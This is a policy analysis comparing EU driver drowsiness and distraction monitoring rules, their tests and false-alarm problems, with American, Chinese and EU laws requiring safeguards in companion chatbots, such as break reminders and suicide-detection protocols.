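The spot-check requires only one test driver. By default, this person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Their eyes must be within 100 millimetres of the reference point front to back and within 50 millimetres vertically, unless the maker uses a recognised standard covering a similar or larger space. The maker may allow test drivers with glasses or beards, but a maker that doubts its system has good reason not to. The spot-check can therefore leave out the long beards that caused problems for ADAC's prototypes.

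Laxton and colleagues had recommended a limited check like this because they could not devise a test for a sufficiently varied population. Manufacturers had little experience with the systems, and few researchers had studied the systems' reliability. Laxton and colleagues wanted manufacturers themselves to supply the evidence for other drivers.

The European Commission adopted this division of labour. The manufacturer must give the technical service results from repeated tests with human drivers, including how many took part, their demographics and how it selected them. It must show that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population, within the limitations it declares. But the Commission sets no minimum number of participants and no pass mark. A manufacturer could declare that certain glasses reduce performance, document the effect and still get approval. The technical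 service would have to decide, without a numerical standard, whether the remaining evidence was good enough.

### Cameras that must not identify the driver

The ban on identifying people from camera images covers everyone in the vehicle. It also rules out confirming a known driver's identity.

The system may continuously record and retain only the data it needs to work, and it must operate in a closed loop. It uses the camera image to decide whether to warn the driver, and the data stays inside the system until it is deleted. By contrast, Seeing Machines' Guardian, which fleet operators can add to existing vehicles, records GPS location and video of the driver with each alarm. This footage helps employers supervise drivers, a use that the closed loop prevents.

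The ban on identification applies to the distraction warning. It doesn't prohibit a separate function from identifying the driver, though general data-protection law applies to that function. Laxton and colleagues found that some systems stored personal data with the driver's consent, for instance to recognise a face and adjust the seat. The same camera might therefore identify the driver to adjust the seat but not to detect distraction.

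The closed loop also makes it hard for the maker and the authorities to learn from cars on the road how often the warnings are wrong, because the system deletes its data at once and nobody outside may see it. To find out, they have to recruit volunteers and install separate recording equipment.

### Gaze compared with sleepiness

Every measurement in the distraction test has a known correct result. When the driver is told to look at the gear shifter, for example, testers can count the absence of a warning as a miss without asking how distracted the driver felt. The 28 looks take roughly ten minutes, not counting preparation and changes of speed. A drowsiness test takes far longer and depends on drivers' ratings of their own drowsiness.

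A sensitivity of 40 per cent in the drowsiness test is poor, but it measures how well the system detects sleepy people, whereas a perfect result in the distraction test shows only that the system can follow one person's eyes to 14 places. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 100 episodes of dangerous distraction include a continuous look into Area 3 that exceeds the time limit. A system that catches only those 20 has a sensitivity of 100 per cent under the rule's definition but 20 per cent for dangerous distraction, half the pass mark for drowsiness. The true share could be much higher or lower. The Department for Transport considers the warning's overall impact "difficult to establish", partly because distraction is subjective.

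Legislators writing AI rules face the same choice between a break reminder, which is easy to test but relies on a crude proxy, and a crisis detector, which addresses the harm more directly but is harder to test.

A measurable proxy can also influence how makers design the product. If customers complain that using the touchscreen sets off warnings, a carmaker can move the screen above the 30-degree line. This might improve safety, because drivers would keep more of the road in view. But the rule would then not require a warning if a driver looked at the screen for ten seconds at 130 km/h, while the car travelled 360 metres.

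## Laws that already require safeguards in AI products

The two car rules give a manufacturer a condition to detect and a test to pass. Legislators and regulators in the United States, China and the European Union have begun to require safeguards in AI products too, mainly in chatbots that people use for company. The American laws specify how often a chatbot must remind users that it is not a person. They also require operators to have some way of recognising suicidal users, but set no limit on how many they may miss.

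| Law | Products covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | AI companions | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures | AI services that imitate human personality | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots, AI-generated content, deepfakes, emotion recognition | In force since 2 August 2026; grace period for marking content ended on 2 December |
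| Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 | AI companions | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Companion chatbots, mainly those open to children | Starts on 1 January 2027, most duties on 1 July |

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 American states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026.

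The definition of a companion chatbot determines which products need the safeguards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. California's new Adam's Law keeps that definition, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Oregon's narrower definition covers only products that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue on personal matters (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). An operator could apparently avoid Oregon's law by stopping its chatbot from asking those questions unprompted. Carmakers can't avoid the EU rules in a comparable way, because those rules cover nearly every new car.

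### Reminders and fixed notices

SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators to tell users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need to give the opening notice only once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

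Three hours has become the usual American interval between reminders, although SB 243 gives no reason for it. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists five states that require reminders every three hours for everyone and four that require them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Washington's hourly notice only repeats that the chatbot is not human and does not suggest a break.

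Legislators still have to define what the timer counts. SB 243 applies to "continuing" interactions, but Gluck points out that it does not specify how long a pause must last to reset the clock. If a short pause is enough, a teenager could spend ten hours a day with a chatbot, in four sessions of two and a half hours, and never see a reminder. The distraction rule has a similar gap for drivers who keep glancing up from a phone.

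The law also requires the reminder only for users the operator "knows" to be minors, so an operator that never asks users their age has to remind very few of them.

Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, closes that gap. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and it replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the phone's operating system will pass on the user's age bracket. For websites, operators will have to follow regulations that the state's attorney general is writing under an earlier social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed regulations would let operators estimate age from a user's face but not rely on the user's own declaration. California has therefore left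 the details of age detection to a regulator, much as Parliament and Council left the details of driver monitoring to the European Commission. SB 243 has no such arrangement for detecting suicidal users.

Adam's Law also sets default time limits that only a parent can change, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors. The June version of the bill, as summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), limited each conversation to one hour and daily use to two hours. Time limits go further than any car warning because they end the activity instead of advising the user to stop.

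China's regulators proposed a shorter interval than the American one. Their December 2025 draft required a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Five government agencies published the final measures in April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the rules now in force may differ from the draft.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty applies from the start of the interaction. It does not depend on how long the interaction lasts or require the provider to detect anything.

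### Recognising a user in crisis

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. The protocol must refer users to a crisis service "upon detection". If the system misses a suicidal user, the operator does not have to make a referral and has broken the law only if its efforts were unreasonable. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York defines self-harm but not what counts as an "expression" of it, and barely explains what "reasonable" means.

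California's SB 243 words the duty differently. It bars a chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and the text doesn't mention whether the system detected this. An injured user could argue that each missed referral is a violation, worth at least $1,000 in damages. The operator could answer that it only had to maintain a protocol, which it did, and the text supports that reading at least as well.

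SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. The phrase appears in the section on annual reports, so it is unclear whether it applies to live detection. Oregon's law explicitly requires "evidence-based methods" for detection, and operators must use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot responds if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington's law requires only "reasonable methods" but also covers eating disorders. It also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it, which amounts to a content filter.

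Adam's Law will require operators to go beyond an ordinary referral when they determine that there is a credible and imminent threat of a child's suicide or self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents, but Eichen and Leong, who are lawyers, describe a choice between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The June version would have required operators to notify the parent by default within 12 hours if there was a "substantial risk" of harm, a lower threshold.

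The Chinese draft came closest to directly requiring providers to detect a user's state. It called for providers to build systems that assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, rather than only react to what users openly write. According to GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025), a provider that identified signs of over-reliance or addiction had to remind the user that the content came from AI.

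From July 2027, California's operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That count will be a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose two operators each report 1,000 referrals. The first had 1,000 suicidal users and referred 900 of them, plus 100 users who were not suicidal, so its sensitivity was 90 per cent. The second had 5,000 suicidal users and referred 1,000 of them, so its sensitivity was 20 per cent.

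### Marking what AI produces

Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that others can detect that AI produced them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act does not specify what share of marks must survive when someone crops a picture or rewrites a paragraph.

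European Commission guidelines on Article 50 and a voluntary code of practice on marking supplement the Act, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 50 itself sets no numerical standard. Providers that breach it face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Luxembourg's business federation FEDIL.

### Where the car rules fit

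These laws impose four kinds of duty, which are to take a fixed action on a timer, to detect a person's state, to have a protocol, and to meet a "reasonable" or "state of the art" standard. Legislators often combine them. New York, for example, requires a protocol that includes reasonable efforts at detection. The table sorts each duty by its main feature.

| Form of duty | Example | Trigger | Required response | Accuracy demanded |
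|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | SB 243, break reminder | Three hours of continuing use by a known minor | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | None |
| Timer that an observation starts | EU distraction warning | Gaze in the low area for 3.5 or 6 seconds | Visual signal with sound or vibration | A warning for every spot tested, with up to two re-tests |
| Detecting a state, with a pass mark | EU drowsiness warning | Level 8 on the Karolinska scale | Warning | Average sensitivity above 40 per cent in the standard simulator test, or the lower-bound alternative |
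| Detecting a state, without a pass mark | Chinese draft, over-reliance | Signs of over-reliance or addiction | Reminder that the content comes from AI | None reported |
| Protocol | SB 243, suicidal users | User expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | No figure; "evidence-based methods" |
| Reasonable efforts | New York, suicidal users | System detects such an expression | Referral to a crisis service | No figure |
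| State of the art | AI Act, marking | Every generated output | Machine-readable mark | "As far as this is technically feasible" |

The distraction warning resembles a break reminder because both run on a timer. The car's timer starts when the driver looks down, so the system needs a camera, and that camera has to be tested. The drowsiness rule is the only one in the table that both requires a system to recognise an inner state and sets a pass mark for doing so. Its closest AI counterparts are the duties to detect suicidal users, which deal with a more dangerous state but set no pass mark.

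### A suicide-detection duty written like a car rule

A legislature that wanted to treat suicidal users the way the European Commission treats drowsy drivers might write something like this:

> When a user's messages reach level [A] on [reference scale], the chatbot must show a link to a crisis line with its next reply and give no information that would help the user self-harm. It must do so in at least [B] per cent of test conversations that reach that level. The test must include at least [C] such conversations in each language the operator offers, and [D] of these must be longer than [E] messages.

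The required response is the easiest part to write, because Oregon has largely done it. From January, companion chatbots there must refer suicidal users to the national 988 crisis line, with contact details and a hyperlink. They may offer a youth line instead to users whom the operator identifies as under 25. The time limit is also simple to write. Because a chatbot answers in turns, the rule can require the referral in its next reply, where a rule for cars would set a limit of 3.5 seconds.

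The reference scale is much harder to set for chatbots. Test drivers can rate their own sleepiness, but asking chatbot users to rate their suicidal thoughts would change the conversation that the test is meant to score. Clinicians have scales for suicidal thoughts, such as the Columbia scale, which ranges from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with the intent to carry it out. But the Columbia scale relies on an interviewer asking set questions, and a chat log may contain none of the answers. Panels of clinicians could rate the logs instead, as sleep experts may rate videos under the drowsiness rule, but they would have no agreed scale for their ratings.

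Without a scale, [A] is meaningless, and legislators also disagree about roughly where it should lie. Washington and Georgia include self-harm linked to eating disorders. MultiState found that Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people. Adam's Law may partly solve this by using two thresholds, a low one for a referral and a high one for stronger action.

The tester also needs conversations to test with. Carmakers can have volunteers drive until they are tired, but nobody can ethically make volunteers suicidal. Using real logs raises privacy problems, and the easiest logs to find are those in which the user was explicit. Clinicians or actors could write conversations, or another AI system could play the user, but both methods would tend to produce the signs that experts already recognise. Users who only hint that they are suicidal are therefore the most likely to be missing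 from the test.

Supporting more languages requires more testing, because people express despair differently in Portuguese and Polish, whereas steering signals probably mean much the same in Lisbon and Warsaw. Teenagers also express despair differently from their parents. With 20 languages and 100 conversations in each, the test set would have 2,000 conversations. If three clinicians rated each one, they would have to complete 6,000 ratings, and an operator may struggle to find clinicians for some of the languages. A regulator could spread the cost by building one set for all operators.

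In long conversations, raters also have to decide when the chatbot should have responded, because a user may reach a crisis over hundreds of messages, none of which is alarming alone. Rating a 400-message conversation after every ten messages would take 40 ratings from each clinician. A companion chatbot that remembers earlier sessions may also have relevant evidence from the week before.

Replaying an old log is not enough either. The user in the log was responding to a particular chatbot, and a more careful chatbot might have led the conversation elsewhere after the third message. The replay is a useful test of whether the new chatbot recognises a crisis in another chatbot's conversation, but it doesn't test how the new chatbot handles a crisis in its own.

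So a legislature could write the response and the time limit today, and it could choose [C], [D] and [E] somewhat arbitrarily, as the European Commission chose ten drivers. It could not sensibly choose [A] or [B]. A California bill called the PAUSE Act goes about that far, specifying the response but leaving the trigger to depend on what is reasonable. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would require a set response, beginning with a warning, to "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others.

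### Vague duties and precise ones

A vague duty can become stricter without a new law. If good detectors become cheap, a court can decide that relying on a list of alarming keywords is no longer a reasonable effort. The drowsiness pass mark, by contrast, appears to have stayed at 40 per cent since 2021. This difference matters more for AI because the products change so fast. California replaced SB 243's exact rules for minors less than nine months after they took effect.

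Vague duties are also harder to satisfy by tuning a product to a test. A carmaker knows the 14 zones where the test driver may look. If a regulator published its 2,000 conversations, an operator could train a chatbot to pass on them and still miss users who phrase things differently. Regulators could keep the conversations secret and replace them regularly, at some cost, but an operator judged on "reasonable efforts" has no fixed set to train on.

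Writing precise requirements also takes time. The EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the delay was meant to allow the necessary standards and support measures to be put in place first. For cars, the Commission kept to the deadlines and set a standard that was easy to meet.

Enforcement is the main argument on the other side. Anyone can check whether a reminder appeared after three hours, but to penalise a poor crisis detector, New York's attorney general would have to show that the operator's efforts were unreasonable, without figures on what other operators achieve. The penalties can reach $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains. California lets users sue under SB 243, but only after they have suffered an injury,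 so courts there will work out what the law requires one case at a time. In the meantime, parents cannot compare two chatbots' detectors, and a small company cannot know whether its own is good enough.

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, but a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version as "overly prescriptive and burdensome", and another group complained of the cost to startups. Some of the bill's wording was detailed but imprecise. For example, the bill defined "excessively sycophantic" replies as those flattering enough to be likely to substantially impair a user's autonomy, which no operator could readily measure.

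The case for vague duties is strongest while nobody can fill in [A] and [B], as is now true for suicidal users, but it weakens if nobody tries to fill them in. A "reasonable" standard rises only when a court, regulator or professional body adds to what it requires, and annual counts of referrals will give them little help in doing so. Legislators could keep the general duty and also require operators to run a common set of test conversations and publish the results, with no pass mark at first. The drowsiness rule already combines a numerical requirement with a general duty to minimise errors, so the two kinds of duty can work together.

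## False alarms in cars and how many drivers accept

Like the drowsiness rule, the distraction rule requires makers to minimise errors but sets no numerical limit. The European Commission singled out false positives as the errors to minimise, but the spot-check counts only missed detections.

### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means

Suppose a drowsiness system judges the driver once every five minutes, and drivers are drowsy in 1 per cent of these intervals. The system detects 40 per cent of the drowsy intervals, roughly the legal pass mark, and wrongly warns in 1 per cent of the alert ones. In 10,000 intervals:

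- 100 are drowsy, and the system warns in 40 of them
- 9,900 are alert, and the system warns in 99 of them

The system gives 139 warnings, of which 40, or 29 per cent, are right. In general:

share of warnings that are right = s × d ÷ (s × d + f × (1 − d))

Here s is the sensitivity, d is the share of intervals in which the driver is drowsy, and f is the share of alert intervals with a false alarm. In the next table, s stays at 40 per cent and d at 1 per cent, and only f changes.

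| Alert intervals with a false alarm | Alert driving per false alarm | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83 hours | 80% |
| 0.4% | 21 hours | 50% |
| 1% | 8 hours | 29% |
| 5% | 1.7 hours | 7% |

A driver would reasonably conclude that a system is usually wrong even if it gave only one false alarm every eight hours of driving. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about one false alarm a week, but a correct warning only about once every three weeks.

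Doubling the sensitivity to 80 per cent would raise the share of correct warnings from 29 to 45 per cent. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it by the same amount, but under the drowsiness rule a manufacturer gets credit only for the higher sensitivity.

The share of warnings that are right also depends heavily on how often the driver is drowsy. If a lorry driver on night shifts is drowsy in 10 per cent of intervals, 82 per cent of the same system's warnings are right. A larger share would be false for a commuter who is rarely drowsy, so the two drivers could reasonably disagree about whether the system works well.

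These rates are invented, and real ones may be worse. The stricter of the two detectors in Hassan Ananda Kumar's thesis gave false alarms in 2 of 27 non-drowsy cases, or about 7 per cent. At that rate, if one case in 100 were drowsy, only about 8 per cent of the detector's warnings would be right. However, 27 cases are far too few to establish its false-alarm rate.

### Six cars on a ten-mile loop

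*Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), from the British car magazine What Car?, reports tests of six models launched since August 2024. Testers drove each car twice around a ten-mile loop that imitated rural main roads and country lanes. On the first circuit, the driver watched the road as much as possible, and any distraction warning was recorded as false. On the second, the driver spent up to five seconds at a time looking at the touchscreen, leaning towards it, looking out of the side window and looking down into their lap.

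| Car | False alarms on the first lap | What the driver was doing | Stars out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda CX-80 | 0 | | 5 |
| Lexus LBX | 0 | | 4 |
| Kia EV3 | 0 | | 4 |
| Volvo EX30 | 0 | | 3 |
| MG HS | 2 | Glancing out of the side window before a manoeuvre; reading a message on the instrument panel | 2 |
| Leapmotor C10 | 3 | Looking at the road ahead; glancing sideways near a junction; reading a message on the instrument panel | 1 |

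In both the MG and the Leapmotor, the warning message on the instrument panel drew the driver's eyes, and the car then gave another warning because the driver had looked at the panel.

The counts leave out some annoyances. The MG repeatedly told its driver they looked tired after five minutes at the wheel, and after a single yawn the Kia judged its driver too tired to continue. The Lexus kept warning its driver until they raised the seat so the camera could see their eyes. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face*, from July 2026, reports similar complaints from reviewers, who say cars mistake ordinary blinking and head movements for drowsiness.

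One lap per car is a very small test. If a system gives one false alarm every ten miles on average, at random, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing a lap without one. The four laps without false alarms don't show that those cars rarely give them. The test is better evidence against the MG and the Leapmotor, since a car with a low false-alarm rate would be unlikely to give two or three in ten miles.

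The distraction rule did not require most of these false alarms, because it covers only long looks into the low area of the cabin. At least five of the six cars warned the driver for looking to the side, and the MG warned the driver after two seconds of looking at the instrument panel. The European Commission allows makers to add extra warnings. A limit on false alarms would miss much of what annoys drivers unless it covered these warnings too.

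The range of results suggests that some makers tune their systems better than others. Euro NCAP's technical director, Richard Schram, told What Car? that keeping the systems from annoying drivers takes a lot of fine tuning and driving on real roads, and that some manufacturers "have been cutting corners". Thatcham Research, which carries out Euro NCAP tests in Britain, has seen problems in cars that makers developed for markets without the EU rules and fitted with the technology later.

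Complaints can push carmakers to improve these systems. Smy reports in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows* that Leapmotor recalibrated some of the C10's assistance systems in Australia after criticism from customers and the press. Mitsubishi made the driver monitoring in its Triton pickup less sensitive in a 2024 update. Smy doesn't report whether the Triton now misses more distracted drivers.

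### How many drivers switch the systems off

The surveys appear to disagree about how well drivers tolerate monitoring.

In January 2025, the polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 1,561 British car owners for the consumer group Which? and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports that 32 per cent had turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring at least some of the time. The figure was higher for speed assistance (46 per cent), lane-keeping (42 per cent) and emergency braking (34 per cent), and slightly lower for blind-spot monitoring (30 per cent).

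American Subaru owners were much more positive. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports an online survey of 3,475 of them, conducted in September 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. DriverFocus uses a camera to monitor drivers for distraction and drowsiness, whether or not the car is helping to steer.

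| Subaru owners' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep the system on for most or all drives | 87% |
| Would want it in their next car | 70% |
| Think it makes them a safer driver (those who use it) | 64% |
| Had a distraction alert in the past 30 days (those who use it) | 97% |
| Had a drowsiness alert in the past 30 days (those who use it) | 37% |
| Turned it off in their profile settings | 4% |

Most drivers had received what they considered false alarms from Subaru's driver attention system, but the great majority still left it on, according to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025). The owners who turned it off in their settings mainly complained of annoyance and too many alerts.

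Smy reports that the insurer AAMI found almost one in five drivers in Australia had turned off some of their assistance systems. Of those, 69 per cent did so because the systems were annoying or distracting. They most often turned off lane-keeping, and Smy gives no separate figure for driver monitoring. He puts the sample at more than 480,000 insurance claimants, which is unusually large for an opinion survey and may be the number of claims AAMI examined. Of the respondents, 59 per cent agreed that assistance systems improve road safety.

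Much of the gap between the British and American results probably comes from differences in the questions. A driver who silences the system once a month would count among both the 32 per cent in Britain who had turned it off and the 87 per cent in the Subaru survey who mostly keep it on. Both figures could be true of the same group of drivers. Because they add up to 119 per cent, at least 19 per cent of that group would have to turn the system off sometimes but leave it on most of the time.

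The quality of the systems is another likely reason. The Subaru survey covers one maker's system, while the British respondents owned many different cars, presumably including some with systems as poor as the MG's and some with systems that only analysed steering.

Subaru also installed DriverFocus without any law requiring it. Makers have a reason to make a feature pleasant to use if it is meant to attract buyers, but may do the minimum if they add it only to get a car approved. Buyers who care about safety may also be more likely to choose a Subaru. Compulsory fitting can't explain much of the British result, because Britain had not adopted the EU rules and most cars on its roads in January 2025 were built before the rules applied to new models anywhere. The 32 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about how Europeans will react to the distraction warning now that every new car has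 one.

None of these surveys compares how often a car gives false alarms with how often its driver turns the system off, so they can't show how many false alarms drivers will accept. They do suggest that drivers will accept some, since Subaru owners put up with alerts they thought were wrong, perhaps because they thought others were right. In the same survey, 12 per cent said they had received a drowsiness warning when they were about to fall asleep, and one such warning may make up for many false ones.

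### Warnings that only seem false

Subaru probably designed its system to give some of the alerts that owners called false. Many owners reported false alarms while changing lanes. The system doesn't issue an alert when the turn signal is on, so IIHS thinks these drivers most likely looked sideways or over their shoulder without signalling. Others received alerts while using the navigation system or adjusting the radio or heating, which takes their eyes off the road.

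These are nuisance alarms by Subaru's definition of distraction. Cox, who led the study, points out that drivers do many things almost unconsciously, without thinking of them as unsafe. If so, drivers who complain about an alert may be the ones who most need it. Cox and colleagues suggest that explaining what the system detects could make drivers more willing to accept it.

The explanation is convincing for the radio but less so for lane changes. A driver who checks over their shoulder is paying attention to traffic, even if they forget to signal. The system uses the turn signal to distinguish these checks from distraction, so it misclassifies a check made without one. IIHS also relied on what drivers remembered and did not observe the alerts, so it could not establish how many were errors.

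The distinction matters for a legal limit because a regulator enforcing one would need recordings of the driver and the road for each alert, and reviewers to judge them against a written definition. Counting complaints would not be enough. Once there was a definition, the testing would be manageable. If a system gives no false alarms in 30 hours of ordinary driving, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its average rate is below one every ten hours.

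Carmakers can also make each nuisance alarm less unpleasant. IIHS research on lane-departure warnings suggests that drivers find vibration less annoying than sound. For attention warnings, IIHS recommends starting with a gentle vibration and adding sound only after repeated signs of distraction or clear danger. The EU distraction rule permits this and lets carmakers adapt the warning to the driver's earlier behaviour. Volvo has also tried to reduce the number of alarms. Its EX90 has two driver-facing cameras, and Volvo says the system allows for small eye and head movements, such as a glance at the navigation screen.

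### How Euro NCAP scores annoyance

Euro NCAP, an independent programme that gives new cars star ratings, has changed its tests partly because of complaints like these. It announced that from 2026 it would assess driver-assistance systems in real-world driving as well as on test tracks, to improve consumer acceptance (Euro NCAP, 2025). Carmakers compete for its stars even though they don't need them to sell a car.

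Euro NCAP's new scheme gives driver monitoring much more weight. Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings* reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts, previously worth two points, are worth 25 of the 100 points in a stage called Safe Driving.

A category called Driver Acceptance does exist, but it rates steering. In Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026), it is worth up to five points:

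- Two points are for lane-keeping that a driver can comfortably override. Holding the wheel against the system must take no more than about 3.5 newton metres of torque, and the car must also correct its path without jerking the wheel or swerving too far.
- Three points are for linking lane-keeping to the driver's state. If the camera shows an attentive driver who seems to be leaving the lane on purpose, the system must hold back or push much less firmly. It must return to full strength when the driver is distracted, or when the car is approaching a road edge or other traffic.

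The driver-facing camera can therefore make another system less irritating. A driver who is watching the road while steering around a parked bicycle should no longer have to fight the steering wheel.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers no points for a low rate of false attention warnings. It requires carmakers to report the true positive rate, or sensitivity. The evidence they submit also has a section for a false-positive dataset, according to Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025).

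The protocol reduces annoyance indirectly by rewarding responses other than warnings. When the driver looks away, the car can prepare to sound its collision warning or brake automatically at least 200 milliseconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. Makers can earn 17.5 of the 25 points for interventions of this kind and 7.5 for warnings. For glances at a mirror or the instrument panel, they can earn points only for interventions. If the system misjudges the driver, the car is usually just readier to brake for a moment, which the driver will seldom notice.

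A car that both warns and intervenes may also stop its distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. This should please drivers who consider the warnings pointless, but a driver who acknowledges the first warning and goes back to a phone would get no more of them on that journey.

In other respects, Euro NCAP's requirements may lead to more warnings. To get full marks for long distraction, a car must warn drivers who look for three or four seconds at places the EU rule leaves out, including the side windows and a passenger in the back seat. In remarks that Smy quotes, Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani told Which? about a similar conflict, in which a car that intervenes sooner is more attractive to insurers but more annoying to drive.

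Euro NCAP could measure false alarms during its road tests. Its *On-road driving* says that testers now drive each model more than 2,000 kilometres across at least three European countries, up from 100 kilometres before 2026, mainly to check whether the car reads speed limits correctly. A distraction system that gave a false alarm every 100 kilometres would give about 20 on such a drive, enough for a rough but useful estimate. Euro NCAP also promises on that page to focus on the reliability and user acceptance of driver monitoring, but its July 2026 protocol doesn't score how well drivers accept the warnings.

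For lorries, Euro NCAP addresses the gap in the drowsiness rule. Its *Occupant Monitoring Test Protocol* uses evidence similar to what makers submit for type approval, and is meant to reward systems that are more sensitive than the law requires and give few false detections.

### The American rule that false alarms helped to stall

In November 2021, the US Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. According to *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report by the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, the system may monitor how the person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must work "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the people in the car. It must also work "accurately", but Congress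 did not specify how accurate it must be.

The potential benefit is large. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes in which at least one driver was over the limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, about 30 per cent of all road deaths.

Americans make an estimated 227 billion trips a year, so NHTSA objects that even a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. These would include stopping sober drivers and letting impaired ones drive. NHTSA does not show its working, and its figure looks too low, because misjudging one trip in 1,000 would mean 227 million errors a year.

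Because impaired trips are rare, even a very accurate system would stop more sober drivers than impaired ones. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. Suppose a system stops 99.9 per cent of impaired trips and wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of the others. It would stop about 127 million impaired trips and 227 million sober ones, so 64 per cent of its stops would be false alarms. A sober person who makes three trips a day would be unable to drive normally about once a year, possibly while trying to reach a hospital.

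NHTSA has not decided what accuracy it would accept. It knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to 99.9 per cent accuracy, and it considers the error rate around the legal alcohol limit unacceptably high. It has been developing breath and touch sensors with a carmakers' coalition since 2008, but no car in production can passively detect whether a driver is over the limit.

The calculation treats a missed drunk driver and a stranded sober one as equal errors, but a rule need not. A system that detected only 40 per cent of impaired trips and wrongly stopped one sober trip in 100,000 would stop about 51 million impaired trips and 2.3 million sober ones a year. Missing 60 per cent of impaired trips would still be an improvement, because without the system every impaired driver can set off. Such a system would be hard to build, and it would be hard to prove that it works. To be 95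 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 sober trips without a false alarm.

NHTSA faces other obstacles besides false alarms. American law requires a test objective enough for a carmaker to know in advance whether a car will pass, and the agency is still developing one. It has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a drunk person, but has no production cars with suitable sensors to try it on. It also has to decide what a car should do if it detects impairment while moving, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

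The European Commission did not need to limit false alarms because the systems it requires only warn the driver. NHTSA could hardly do the same, because a false alarm might keep an American driver from leaving home. In a January 2024 notice, NHTSA had already named avoiding false positives as a remaining challenge. The notice drew more than 3,000 comments.

The deadline for a final rule was November 2024, although the law allows an extension of up to three years. Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026) reports that on 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to cut off funding for the rule, by 268 votes to 164. A month later, NHTSA told Congress that its findings had not materially changed since December 2024, and gave no date for proposing a rule. Carmakers still appear to have no standard to meet in late 2026, so Carscoops' prediction in July that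 driver monitoring would become compulsory in new American cars by 2027 looks wrong.

Voluntary incentives may come first. IIHS plans to include features that address impaired driving in the criteria for its highest safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering telling car buyers which models have the technology.

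## Detection targets and false-alarm limits for AI safeguards

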